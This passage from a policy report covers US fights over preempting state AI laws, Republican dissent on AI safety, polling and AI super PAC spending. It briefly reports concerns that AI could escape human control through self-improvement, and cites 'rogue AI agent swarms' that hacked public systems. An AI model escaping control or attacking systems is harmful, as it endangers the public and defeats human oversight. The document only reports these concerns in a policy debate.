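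Trump had now taken a public side, but some Republicans still objected, openly disagreeing with him. UnHerd (2025) listed Hawley, Paul, Sanders and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida among the opponents, alongside California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom. Thune called the idea "controversial" and said the White House was looking for a version that "preserves states' rights." Cruz told Fox News that the White House was "driving" the talks. The defense-bill ban did not become law.

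On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and withholding funds. It required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the federal broadband money that isn't used to build networks.

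Alan Butler, head of the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to ban state AI regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The attorney general can still argue in court that the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides a state's rules, so the order's effect on state law depends largely on judges.

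A lawsuit can put pressure on a state before a judge rules. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required developers and users of certain high-risk systems to take care to avoid discrimination. On May 14, 2026, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements." The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the lawsuits influenced the change.

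The White House went back to Congress on March 20, 2026, with a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The 2025 moratorium, by contrast, would have restrained the states without setting any federal standard. EPIC still considered the framework "light on protection." It would bind states or companies only if Congress turned it into a statute.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, tried a different approach on July 1, 2026, a year after the Senate vote, when its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek public comment on a proposed policy statement. The statement relies on implied preemption, under which federal law can displace a conflicting state law even if Congress never explicitly said so. It would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied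 that the FTC cannot preempt state law. A policy statement sets out an agency's view of the law, and a state that disagreed could still ask a court to decide.

| Attempt | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget-bill moratorium, 2025 | House version: bar state AI regulation for ten years. Senate version: attach the bar to federal money | The Senate removed it |
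| Defense-bill provision, late 2025 | Effectively ban state AI laws | Congress did not enact it |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Challenge state laws in court and withhold some broadband money | Trump signed it, but its legal theory awaits a court ruling |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Ask Congress for a light national standard | Congress has not enacted it |
| FTC policy statement, July 2026 | Declare that federal law already displaces some state AI laws | Still a proposal |

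### One national market or states' rights

Republicans who favor preemption argue that AI companies operate in one national market and need one set of rules. Kat Cammack, a Florida congresswoman, said in March 2026 that companies could not survive under 50 state frameworks, NEPM reported. At a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing in September 2025, its chair, Darrell Issa of California, estimated that states had about a thousand pieces of AI legislation. He warned that conflicting rules would lead companies to delay releasing products, and that China would benefit from the delay. The hearing's title presented the choice as one between a nationwide strategy and "Californication" (House Judiciary Committee, *AI at a Crossroads*, 2026).

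A company that releases the same model in every state may follow the strictest large state's rules in all of them, so Texans could end up living under rules that California legislators wrote. Republicans who normally defend states' rights can therefore support preemption to keep one state from setting the rules for others.

The complaint about a patchwork of laws is strongest when a company can't obey two requirements at once. For example, Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said some online-safety laws require companies to verify users' ages but also restrict the collection or storage of the personal information they need to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He added that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses.

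This argument is weaker when state laws differ only in how strict they are. A developer can usually satisfy two reporting deadlines by meeting the earlier one. Complying with many laws still costs money, even when a developer can comply with all of them.

Republicans who defend state AI laws answer that states have acted while Congress has not. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, had just helped pass protections for children when she learned that the moratorium would undo them. Her legislature meets only every two years, so it could not have responded quickly. Eric Lucero, a Minnesota state lawmaker, pointed out that many other industries already work under different state and local rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State* (2025). Greene objected to restricting states for a decade when nobody knew what AI would be able to do by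 the end of it.

*AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* contains another argument against acting early. The moratorium would have blocked enforcement of existing state laws. If Congress can do that, it can wait until a state law causes trouble and then override it. A supporter of preemption could reply that Congress is slow and that companies would pay to comply in the meantime. That cost is real, but it is a better reason to override particular laws than to block every state AI law in advance.

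Some Republicans who defend state power also accept a federal role in regulating AI. Paxton supported limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A federal law limited to frontier developers might meet less Republican resistance than the 2025 moratorium did, because it would leave in place most of the state laws these Republicans defended.

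### What Democrats want in return

Most Democrats object to giving up state laws before there is a strong federal standard. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on House Energy and Commerce, said at a November 2025 hearing that Congress had no reason to stop states from regulating AI when it had not passed a similar law itself. Lori Trahan called the Republican effort "regressive" and "unconstitutional" at the same hearing.

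Less than seven months later, she and Obernolte proposed their own three-year override of some state AI laws (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their bill became the FRONTIER Act. Unlike the moratorium, it would put federal duties on large developers in exchange for the override.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to the 2025 moratorium for much the same reason as Pallone, though Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supported it. He wrote that without a federal plan, the moratorium would produce "the worst of both worlds," because states could not act and there would be "no national policy as a backstop," according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. He was willing to let a national transparency standard replace state standards once it existed.

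Democrats also worry about losing the right to sue. Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, told Issa's subcommittee that a broad preemption law could remove common-law claims that judges have developed, such as negligence and product liability. He cited *Riegel v. Medtronic*, in which the Supreme Court held that state "requirements" in a federal law included common-law duties. By the same reasoning, a federal law that displaced state AI requirements could stop a parent from suing over harm a chatbot did to their child, unless Congress wrote an exception. The FRONTIER Act has an exception for generally applicable law, which answers much of Johnson's objection, but courts would still have to decide which claims it covers.

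### One state duty under three federal rules

Fiefia's Utah bill can illustrate the practical effect of these proposals. It would require AI companies to report incidents, publish their safety protocols and protect whistleblowers on their staff. Fiefia withdrew the bill in 2026 and plans to bring it back. Suppose Utah enacts the incident-reporting duty after Congress has passed a federal law.

A full moratorium like the one the House passed in 2025 would bar Utah from enforcing the duty for ten years. No federal reporting duty would replace it, so a company would not have to disclose an incident unless another law required it. Under Cruz's Senate version, Utah could enforce the duty but would lose its share of the money. The Blackburn-Cruz exemption probably would not have helped, because the duty applies specifically to AI companies.

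Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states for three years from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: incident reporting, outside audits and transparency about risks. Utah would therefore have to wait to impose its incident-reporting rule, though it could argue that the obligation was not "new" if it had passed the rule before the federal law. Utah's employee protections appear to fall outside all three areas and might survive. Fiefia opposes the provision because, he said, "three years is a lifetime in AI."

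**Under floor preemption**, which Trahan proposed on November 19, 2026, Utah's duty would remain in force if it were more protective than the federal one and be preempted if it were weaker. The table compares two possible Utah deadlines with a federal requirement to report within 15 days. All three are invented for the example.

| Federal approach | Utah requires a report in 3 days | Utah requires a report in 30 days |
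|---|---|---|
| Full moratorium with no federal duty | No enforceable deadline | No enforceable deadline |
| Three-year bar with a federal duty | 15 days | 15 days |
| Floor preemption with a federal duty | 3 days in Utah, 15 days elsewhere | 15 days |

Floor preemption meets the main Democratic objection because it would override only state rules weaker than the federal ones. But states could still set stricter rules, so supporters of a single national market would get much less than they want. For example, Utah could require reports within three days and California within two, and a company would have to keep track of both.

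Most safety duties are also harder to compare than deadlines. Suppose Utah requires reports within three days but only when someone has been hurt, while federal law allows 15 days but also covers near misses. Utah would get reports sooner, but the federal law would cover more incidents. Congress would have to say who decides which rule is more protective, or leave companies and states to argue about it in court.

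## Why have some Republicans broken with their party on AI safety?

Republicans who defended state AI laws did not necessarily want federal ones. Rand Paul opposed the moratorium in 2025 but a year later blocked John Kennedy's bill to require kill switches. A smaller group of Republicans has warned about frontier AI itself, and most of them have asked Congress to act. They include Senators Kennedy and Josh Hawley and Representatives Nathaniel Moran, Jay Obernolte, Anna Paulina Luna and Eli Crane, a former Navy SEAL from Arizona. They have broken with their party in different ways and for different reasons.

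### Four kinds of dissent

A Republican can break with the party on AI by voting against its leaders, sponsoring a safety bill with a Democrat, demanding floor time or contradicting President Trump. The table groups such members by what they had done by the end of September 2026.

| Kind of dissent | Who took part |
|---|---|
| Voting against party leaders on a frontier safety bill | None of them, because no such bill had reached a recorded floor vote |
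| Sponsoring a safety bill with a Democrat | Hawley with Richard Blumenthal, Moran with Ted Lieu, Obernolte with Lori Trahan |
| Demanding floor time | Luna, who asked Speaker Johnson for a special session; Kennedy, who asked the Senate to pass his bill at once; Hawley and Obernolte, who signed letters asking leaders to take up AI bills |
| Contradicting Trump | Kennedy on the danger, Hawley on whether Congress should regulate |

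Crane doesn't clearly fit any row. At a House roundtable in April 2026, he asked whether people in the AI race "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction," AP reported. He was not contradicting Trump, who first called such fears a hoax five months later, and his question did not commit him to any policy.

Obernolte is the least rebellious of the sponsors. He led the task force that Johnson helped appoint, and his bill would override some state laws, as party leaders want. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, he and two other Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, joined seven Democrats on September 15 in a letter asking the House leaders of both parties to "immediately take up" AI oversight legislation and advance a bill "as soon as practicable."

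A tougher letter from Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, was already circulating. It asked Johnson to bring the House back immediately and keep it in session until Congress advanced AI safeguards. The four signers named in *Scoop* (Solender, 2026) were all Democrats, though others may have signed later. Obernolte and his two Republican colleagues had chosen a request that left the schedule to Johnson.

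### Why Cruz and Thune are a different case

Ted Cruz and John Thune have also departed from Trump's position. Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee and Thune is Senate majority leader, so they can negotiate a bill with Amy Klobuchar and decide whether to advance it. The other dissenters need their help to get a vote.

Thune was interested in the issue before the September alarm. He told Reuters in late July that he had been working on the bill "for quite a while," CNA reported. Cruz changed his tone more sharply. He led the Senate push for the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but in September 2026 he told CNN that AI needed "substantially more regulation" and called the warnings "scary as hell," according to The American Conservative's *Potential Vance Challengers Adopt AI Criticism Ahead Of ’28*.

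Cruz's two positions can be reconciled because a federal safety law could also displace state laws. That would give him part of what he wanted in 2025, and he would need Democratic votes to pass it. He and Thune had not released their text by mid-September, so it was not yet clear how much state law they would try to displace.

Thune's and Cruz's leadership positions also limit what they can do. Hawley can introduce a bill that most Republican senators dislike, but Thune would divide his own party if he brought such a bill to the floor. Cruz told Roll Call that his committee was working on a possible AI markup and that the question was whether it could get bipartisan agreement.

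### Distrust of technology companies

Hawley has explained his reasons at length, and he has been attacking technology companies since well before September 2026. A year earlier, he warned the National Conservatism Conference that "tech barons" would gain unprecedented wealth and influence from AI (UnHerd, 2025). In January 2026, he told Axios that AI companies would get "filthy rich" and asked whether children, parents and workers would benefit too (*Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy*, 2026).

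AI executives asked for regulation in September, but at a hearing on September 30, Hawley said "no, no, no" to giving their companies an antitrust exemption, letting them write the rules or letting them collude further. He wanted to make companies liable for damage caused by AI agents they had designed recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. His opposition to an antitrust exemption also puts him at odds with supporters of safety rules who would waive antitrust law so that companies could slow down together.

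Other Republicans distrust the same companies and therefore doubt the apocalyptic warnings about AI. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) described Republicans who dismissed those warnings as a money grab. Several of Trump's allies questioned the motives of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). The Defense Department posted a graphic promoting "Americanism, not effective altruism," a reference to a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk.

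Distrust therefore explains what kind of law Hawley wants better than why he wants one. A Republican who thinks executives are making up the danger has no reason to regulate it, but Hawley had already seen harm that he believed was real.

### Children, faith and jobs

Hawley told Axios that his view hardened after he talked to parents whose children had been harmed, or had died by suicide, after using AI chatbots. Hawley, who has young children, said the parents' accounts and the chat records "convinced me, to my core" that Congress had to act. After jury verdicts related to children's online safety in March 2026, he called for a ban on AI chatbots for minors, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026).

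Hawley's objections are also religious and philosophical. He told Axios that chatbots were challenging people's religious beliefs and that Congress should "put a stop to" it. His 2025 speech attacked transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human nature. He said it "rejects the common man's worth" (Senator Hawley's office, *ICYMI*, 2025).

Luna expressed similar fears at a House Oversight hearing well before she called for a special session. "We are not gods or God," she told a panel of AI experts. She worried that rich people would get brain chips and become an enhanced elite, according to Raw Story's *'Superhumans' are 'real concern'*.

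Neither Hawley nor Luna adopted these concerns in response to the September warnings. But the concerns don't lead directly to testing frontier models, since Congress could address Hawley's worries about children by banning companion chatbots for minors and Luna's worries about brain implants by regulating the implants. Hawley has sponsored both a child-safety bill and a frontier testing bill with Blumenthal. His reasons for the first may have made him more willing to support the second, because both rest on the view that companies won't protect the public without a law.

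Concern about jobs is a weaker explanation for Republican support for safety tests, because a model that passes every test could still replace workers. Hawley warned in 2025 that AI would push aside truckers, cashiers and entry-level professionals, and he has proposed making companies disclose layoffs caused by AI. Fear of unemployment gives Republicans a reason to be hostile to AI companies, but it doesn't give them a way to deal with a model that escapes human control.

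### Loss of control and national security

Kennedy's reasons match his bill most closely. Raw Story reported that he talked about "the Terminator risk," the possibility that AI systems could become something like an independent species that does not share human values. He told the Senate on September 16 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, could in the worst case put a model beyond human control. His bill responds directly to that fear with a federal requirement for a kill switch. He would have the companies control the switch rather than the government, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

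Hawley said on September 30 that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and he complained about companies that talk about the end of the world but avoid responsibility for it. His examples were an AI agent that crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that he and Blumenthal, in a letter to congressional leaders, cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites and systems. Republicans can therefore support testing without believing the most extreme predictions, which many of Hawley's colleagues reject.

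Moran's reasons are harder to establish. His kill-switch bill with Lieu was one of several existing proposals in which the warnings revived interest. He sits on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, which suggests an interest in national security. But his September statement on X that "Congress cannot ignore the realities of AI" gives little indication of his motive.

Concern about national security can lead Republicans to support safety rules or to support building more powerful AI. Obernolte and the other signers of the September 15 letter told House leaders that recent AI incidents had "profound implications for economic and national security." At the April roundtable where Crane spoke, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that the United States could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not address key security concerns. Johnson makes the opposite argument,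 that regulation would give China the lead.

Luna has argued both sides of this issue. At her earlier hearing, she said she feared that another country would "control the world" if the United States did not invent the first AI superweapon, and she asked whether the government should build a "guardian AI" to defend the country. A special session on AI would not necessarily have led her to vote for slower development.

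### States' rights, voters and retirement

Support for states' rights explains why some Republicans opposed the moratorium, but not why others want federal safety rules. Paul opposed the moratorium and then Kennedy's bill, consistently resisting federal power. Obernolte's bill would extend federal power at the states' expense. Hawley opposed the moratorium but wants federal rules, so concern for the states cannot be his only reason.

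Some dissenters think voters are on their side. In January, Hawley urged Republicans to stand with working people who feared that data centers would raise their electricity bills. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's dismissal of AI risk "the least popular position in America." But Representative Byron Donalds of Florida opposes a blanket federal moratorium on state AI laws even though he told NOTUS that he did not think voters would turn against Republicans over the issue.

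Thom Tillis, who is retiring, is the clearest case of a member free from re-election pressure. That freedom made it easier for him to reject Trump's "hoax" label, but he still wanted industry to start the rule-making and did not want strict rules.

Electoral security cannot explain most of the other Republicans' breaks with the party either. Hawley and Kennedy had some protection because neither was on the ballot in 2026. But Moran, Luna, Obernolte and Crane spoke about AI risk even though every House seat was up for election that year.

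### Conservative allies outside Congress

Republican dissenters have support from conservatives who distrust both the AI industry and the Democrats. *The right's looming war over AI*, an article in the Christian magazine WORLD, reports that on the day of Hawley's 2025 speech, Altman and other technology executives sat with Trump and praised his support for business. By then, part of the conservative movement saw Trump's new allies in the technology industry as opponents.

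Steve Bannon has asked for more than the Republican sponsors have. In May 2026, he and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter urging the President to require testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before companies deploy them. The conservative group Humans First organized the letter, and the activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser also signed it. The signers compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation and warned that powerful models could help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

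Axios reported that even administration officials who favored testing had backed away from government approval. Approval lets the government block a release, while testing may only show officials what a model can do. Hawley described his testing bill as "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). Bannon is closer to Democrats who want a strong federal regulator, and in September he spoke at the same Washington event as Trahan and Bernie Sanders.

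Daniel Cochrane is a senior fellow at the Institute for Family Studies, a group that promotes marriage and the welfare of children. NEPM reported that he credited Texas, Florida and Utah with holding technology companies accountable while lobbyists kept Congress from acting. He worried that a broad federal ban on state laws would mean that nobody acted, and he praised Hawley's GUARD Act, which would restrict AI companions for children.

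The Institute for Family Studies has also publicized opposition among Republicans in the states. More than 50 Republican lawmakers from 22 states told Trump in March 2026 that they were "deeply concerned" about White House efforts to shut down state regulation, according to the institute's *The White House’s AI Strongarming Frustrates Fellow Republicans* (2026).

Bannon and the institute can therefore both support Hawley but disagree about a particular bill. Obernolte's bill would require much less of companies than the government approval system Bannon wants. A bill that created that system in exchange for broad preemption could lose the institute's support.

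### Is the dissent only position-taking?

All of these members could be sincere and still have little effect on the law. Political scientists use the term position-taking for announcing a view to get credit for it, whether or not the announcement leads to anything. This is easy when no vote is scheduled, because a member can sound alarmed about AI without choosing between a bill and the President.

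In September, Kennedy, Hawley and Sanders all had AI proposals, but none had a timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Kennedy thought his own was the only practical one in the near term. He told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*) that a wider AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too.

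Some dissenters also stand to gain politically. The American Conservative described criticism of AI as a way for Cruz and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida to distinguish themselves from Vice President Vance before the 2028 presidential election. Hawley is another possible candidate. In July 2026, the group Public First Action announced a $15 million campaign to support Republicans who backed AI guardrails, including Hawley and Donalds, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.

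Luna's record gives the sceptics their best comparison because it shows what she can do to force an issue. In June 2026, she froze House floor votes to demand that the Senate pass the SAVE Act, a voter-eligibility bill that Trump wanted (Raw Story, *Mike Johnson clashes with MAGA Republican over control of Congress*, 2026). At the time, Johnson could lose only three Republican votes and still pass major legislation (Bullis, *Johnson confronts GOP rebellion over SAVE Act as House returns*, 2026). Luna signaled in mid-July that she would end the revolt, but Johnson still had to deal with other holdouts (Hill, *Luna signals she will end revolt*, 2026).

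Luna publicly asked Johnson for a special session on AI. The House then passed a bill on data centers' electricity costs and left for its recess a day early, and nobody stopped its business over AI. Luna had stopped it in June to help Trump pass his own bill. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a similar revolt over AI would have meant defying him, but it shows that she was willing to go much further for an outcome the President wanted.

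Other members have taken some political risks. Hawley opposed the moratorium before the 99 to 1 vote, when its defeat was not yet certain, and continued to oppose the idea after Trump publicly backed it. He also sponsored bills that AI companies had specifically spoken out against. He took these positions a year before the September alarm, so it can't explain them, though as a possible presidential candidate he could have been planning more than a year ahead.

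The Republican state lawmakers who wrote to Trump took a different risk, because his executive order could cost their states broadband funding. They also had less national publicity to gain than a senator would.

Kennedy's case is mixed. He forced a fellow Republican to object publicly to his bill. He also turned down Paul's offer of a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, which he could have claimed as a partial success, because he thought another study would cause more delay. But his request for unanimous consent could not produce a recorded vote against him, and part of his aim was to shame colleagues, whether or not the bill passed. He told them that without pressure they would never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts," according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

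These consequences are real but small. Signing a discharge petition against Johnson's wishes would be harder. If every Democrat had signed a petition in late October 2026, it would have needed only four Republican signatures. Moran, Obernolte, Franklin and Fitzpatrick, who had already spoken up, could have supplied them. But they had only asked their leaders to act, and they would first have had to agree with the Democrats on a bill.

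A Republican who has told constituents that AI might escape human control will find it harder to explain a later vote against a modest safety bill. Public statements like this are weak evidence of how a member will vote, but they are a better guide to who is open to persuasion, which helps Democratic sponsors decide which Republicans to approach.

### What holds other Republicans in line

Trump is the most obvious reason for Republicans to stay quiet, but his possible successor matters too. The American Conservative described Vance as the clear front-runner for 2028 and predicted that he would campaign as a technology optimist. A member who wants a good relationship with either man has little reason to lead a fight over AI regulation.

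Johnson also questioned the timing of the September warnings, noting that the election was 49 days away and saying that "a catastrophe is created, the media gets spun up." Republicans who agree with him can dismiss the call for urgent action as a Democratic campaign tactic. This argument is weaker after an election, and it doesn't explain the much earlier warnings from Hawley, Luna and Crane.

Many Republicans also see AI mainly as an opportunity. At the April roundtable, Eric Burlison of Missouri compared one company's automated manufacturing to Star Trek and asked what congressional districts could do to attract AI firms. Members can announce a new factory or data center at home, but it is harder to show voters that a safety law prevented a disaster.

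Others accept that AI may be dangerous but distrust broad rules. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes drug prescriptions. The conservative writer Bolt (2026) defended Paul's objection in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*. Careful drafting could answer much of the objection, since a bill can cover only the most capable general-purpose models and leave medical software alone, but this won't reassure a member who thinks Congress drafts badly.

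Republicans who disagree with Trump have also not agreed on an alternative, though most of the Republicans who spoke to MS NOW thought the party should not adopt his position, according to Raw Story. They were divided even on children's online safety, with some wanting to make platforms liable for harm and others preferring transparency and parental controls. On September 15, Johnson said he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House, possibly within a week, which gave undecided Republicans a reason to wait.

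## Do voters and campaign money push the parties apart on AI?

Republican politicians who oppose new AI rules have less support from their own voters than they might expect. In polls from 2025 and 2026, about half or more of Republicans said they were worried about AI or wanted the government to regulate it strictly. Democrats were often more worried, but voters in the two parties were closer together than their members of Congress. Campaign money is harder to sort by party because the two largest AI spending networks each supported both Republicans and Democrats.

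### How far apart are the voters?

*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, reprinted in the Cobb County Courier) reports that 58 percent of Americans in a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. Party made no significant difference after the researchers accounted for income, age, ideology and other traits. But ideology overlaps heavily with party, so controlling for it removes part of the difference between the parties.

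The table compares this poll with three others. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) describes a survey of 5,023 adults from June 9 to 15, 2025, and counts independents who lean toward a party with that party. Ipsos polled adults for ABC News and The Washington Post in October 2026, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports the last poll, by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC.

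| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Amherst, published July 2025 | The government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| UMass Amherst, published July 2025 | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
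| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk that AI's growth leads to human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

The parties seem further apart on AI in Congress than among voters. In Mathur's count for NOTUS, the share of members critical of AI was about 45 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. On the closest question for voters, whether AI is bad for society, the difference was 16 points. The measures differ and Mathur's count was incomplete, but the contrast is probably too large for those problems to explain all of it.

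Voters may be moving apart, though. From 2021, Pew found Republicans more worried about AI than Democrats, only 31 percent of whom were more concerned than excited that year. By June 2025 the two groups were equally worried, and by October 2026 Democrats were more worried in both polls. The pollsters asked different questions, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

Voters who agree that the government should do more about AI may also disagree about what it should do. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens and found that two in three thought the government had done too little to rein in AI, with almost no difference between the parties. A Democrat who wants to ban superintelligence and a Republican who wants to keep chatbots away from children could both give that answer.

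Voters who want AI regulation don't necessarily want Congress to write it. Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters from December 12 to 15, 2025, and asked who should oversee AI. Of those polled, 28 percent chose the industry itself, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation, the position closest to Trump's. Dean Ball, the lead author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said in Politico's *Poll* (2026) that Republican voters mostly reject the idea that no regulation is best.

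### How much does the wording matter?

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction from AI vary widely with the question asked. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favors caution in deploying AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that three in four Democrats and Republicans alike believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Two years later, smaller majorities in both parties told the UMass pollsters that AI *will* threaten humanity's future. In October 2026, only a third of adults told Ipsos that the risk of extinction was high.

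Worry about AI grew in the meantime, with 63 percent in the Fox poll extremely or very worried, up seven points in two years. The decline therefore more likely comes from the wording, since saying that something could eventually happen takes much less conviction than calling the risk high. A senator could accurately cite the first poll to show that both parties' voters fear extinction, and a colleague could accurately cite the last to show that most don't.

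Mentioning China also changes the answers, but not always in the direction Speaker Johnson would want. Fox asked voters to choose between a careful approach that manages potential risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. Competition gets more support when pollsters ask about it as a separate goal. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans think the US must develop AI faster than China. That survey, of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, 2026, also found that most wanted development to slow down and very few wanted it to stop.

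These answers can be consistent, because a person can want to stay ahead of China and believe that the US can be careful without losing its lead. Johnson argues that it can't. Fox's question comes closest to posing that trade-off, but it is a poor test of his argument because it presents caution as a way to manage risk without mentioning that the US might lose its lead as a result. AP-NORC asked people to rate priorities separately, and slightly fewer than half rated competing with China as extremely or very important, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control. Republicans gave competition a higher priority than Democrats did.

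None of these polls isolates the effect of mentioning China. To do that, a pollster would have to ask a random half of the sample the same question without mentioning China.

### Do party leaders change voters' minds?

No published experiment appears to have measured how a statement by Trump, Hawley or another named party leader changes voters' views of AI rules. The closest large test used invented politicians. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and randomly assigned them to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement.

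Among those who read nothing, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Results were similar in all three countries. These effects are modest and would not turn a majority for intervention into a majority against it.

The statements had more influence on people who had previously disagreed with them, so they brought opinions closer together. That might not happen if the statements came from a real politician, since a Republican may discount a warning from Sanders. The statements also dealt mainly with jobs and the economy, and a warning about losing control of AI could have a different effect.

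Polls may overstate political pressure on AI. In the same experiment, almost 43 percent of respondents said they would sign a petition about AI, but only around 3 percent went to the website and signed one.

Experiments on other issues suggest that a statement from Trump himself could have more effect. *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?* found that people moved toward whatever position the researchers attributed to him. Republicans who cared about an issue resisted when he took a liberal position on it, but followed him even more readily when he took a conservative one. Opposing regulation is a familiar conservative position, so Republicans who care about AI may be especially open to Trump's view of it. But the result may not carry over to AI, which has not had a settled party line for long.

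Other studies of AI opinion do not settle whether voters follow their party's leaders. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, randomly varied both the message and its source in a US survey, but their abstract gives no effect sizes. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found Democratic supporters more favorable to moderating what AI systems produce. This could be because they followed their leaders or because they chose the party that already shared their values.

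In the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, voters agreed more strongly with statements from Hawley and Pope Leo XIV than with those from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies. Each man made a different argument, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the argument.

Accounts of real incidents may persuade voters better than warnings from AI leaders do. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups in which the first script cited Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk on catastrophic risk. Participants treated the danger as conjecture. For the second round, the researchers replaced those names with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and the argument became much more persuasive. The focus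 groups were small and had no control group, so they can't give a reliable effect size. Still, the results suggest that voters' views could shift as more of them learn about such incidents.

### Who paid for the AI campaigns?

Most of the AI policy spending in the congressional races came from two rival networks. Both used super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates they support.

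**Leading the Future** started in August 2025 and favors a single national approach to AI regulation. Its donors include Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its arm for Democrats is Think Big, and its arm for Republicans is American Mission. **Public First** supports candidates who want stricter oversight. It is led by former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Anthropic is its largest known backer.

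Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reviewed Federal Election Commission (FEC) records and found spending linked to Leading the Future in 36 House and Senate races. It also reported that Public First Action, part of the Public First network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee's FEC filing showed $50.3 million raised directly. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm that can run issue ads without naming its donors, so the FEC filings do not cover all of the network's money.

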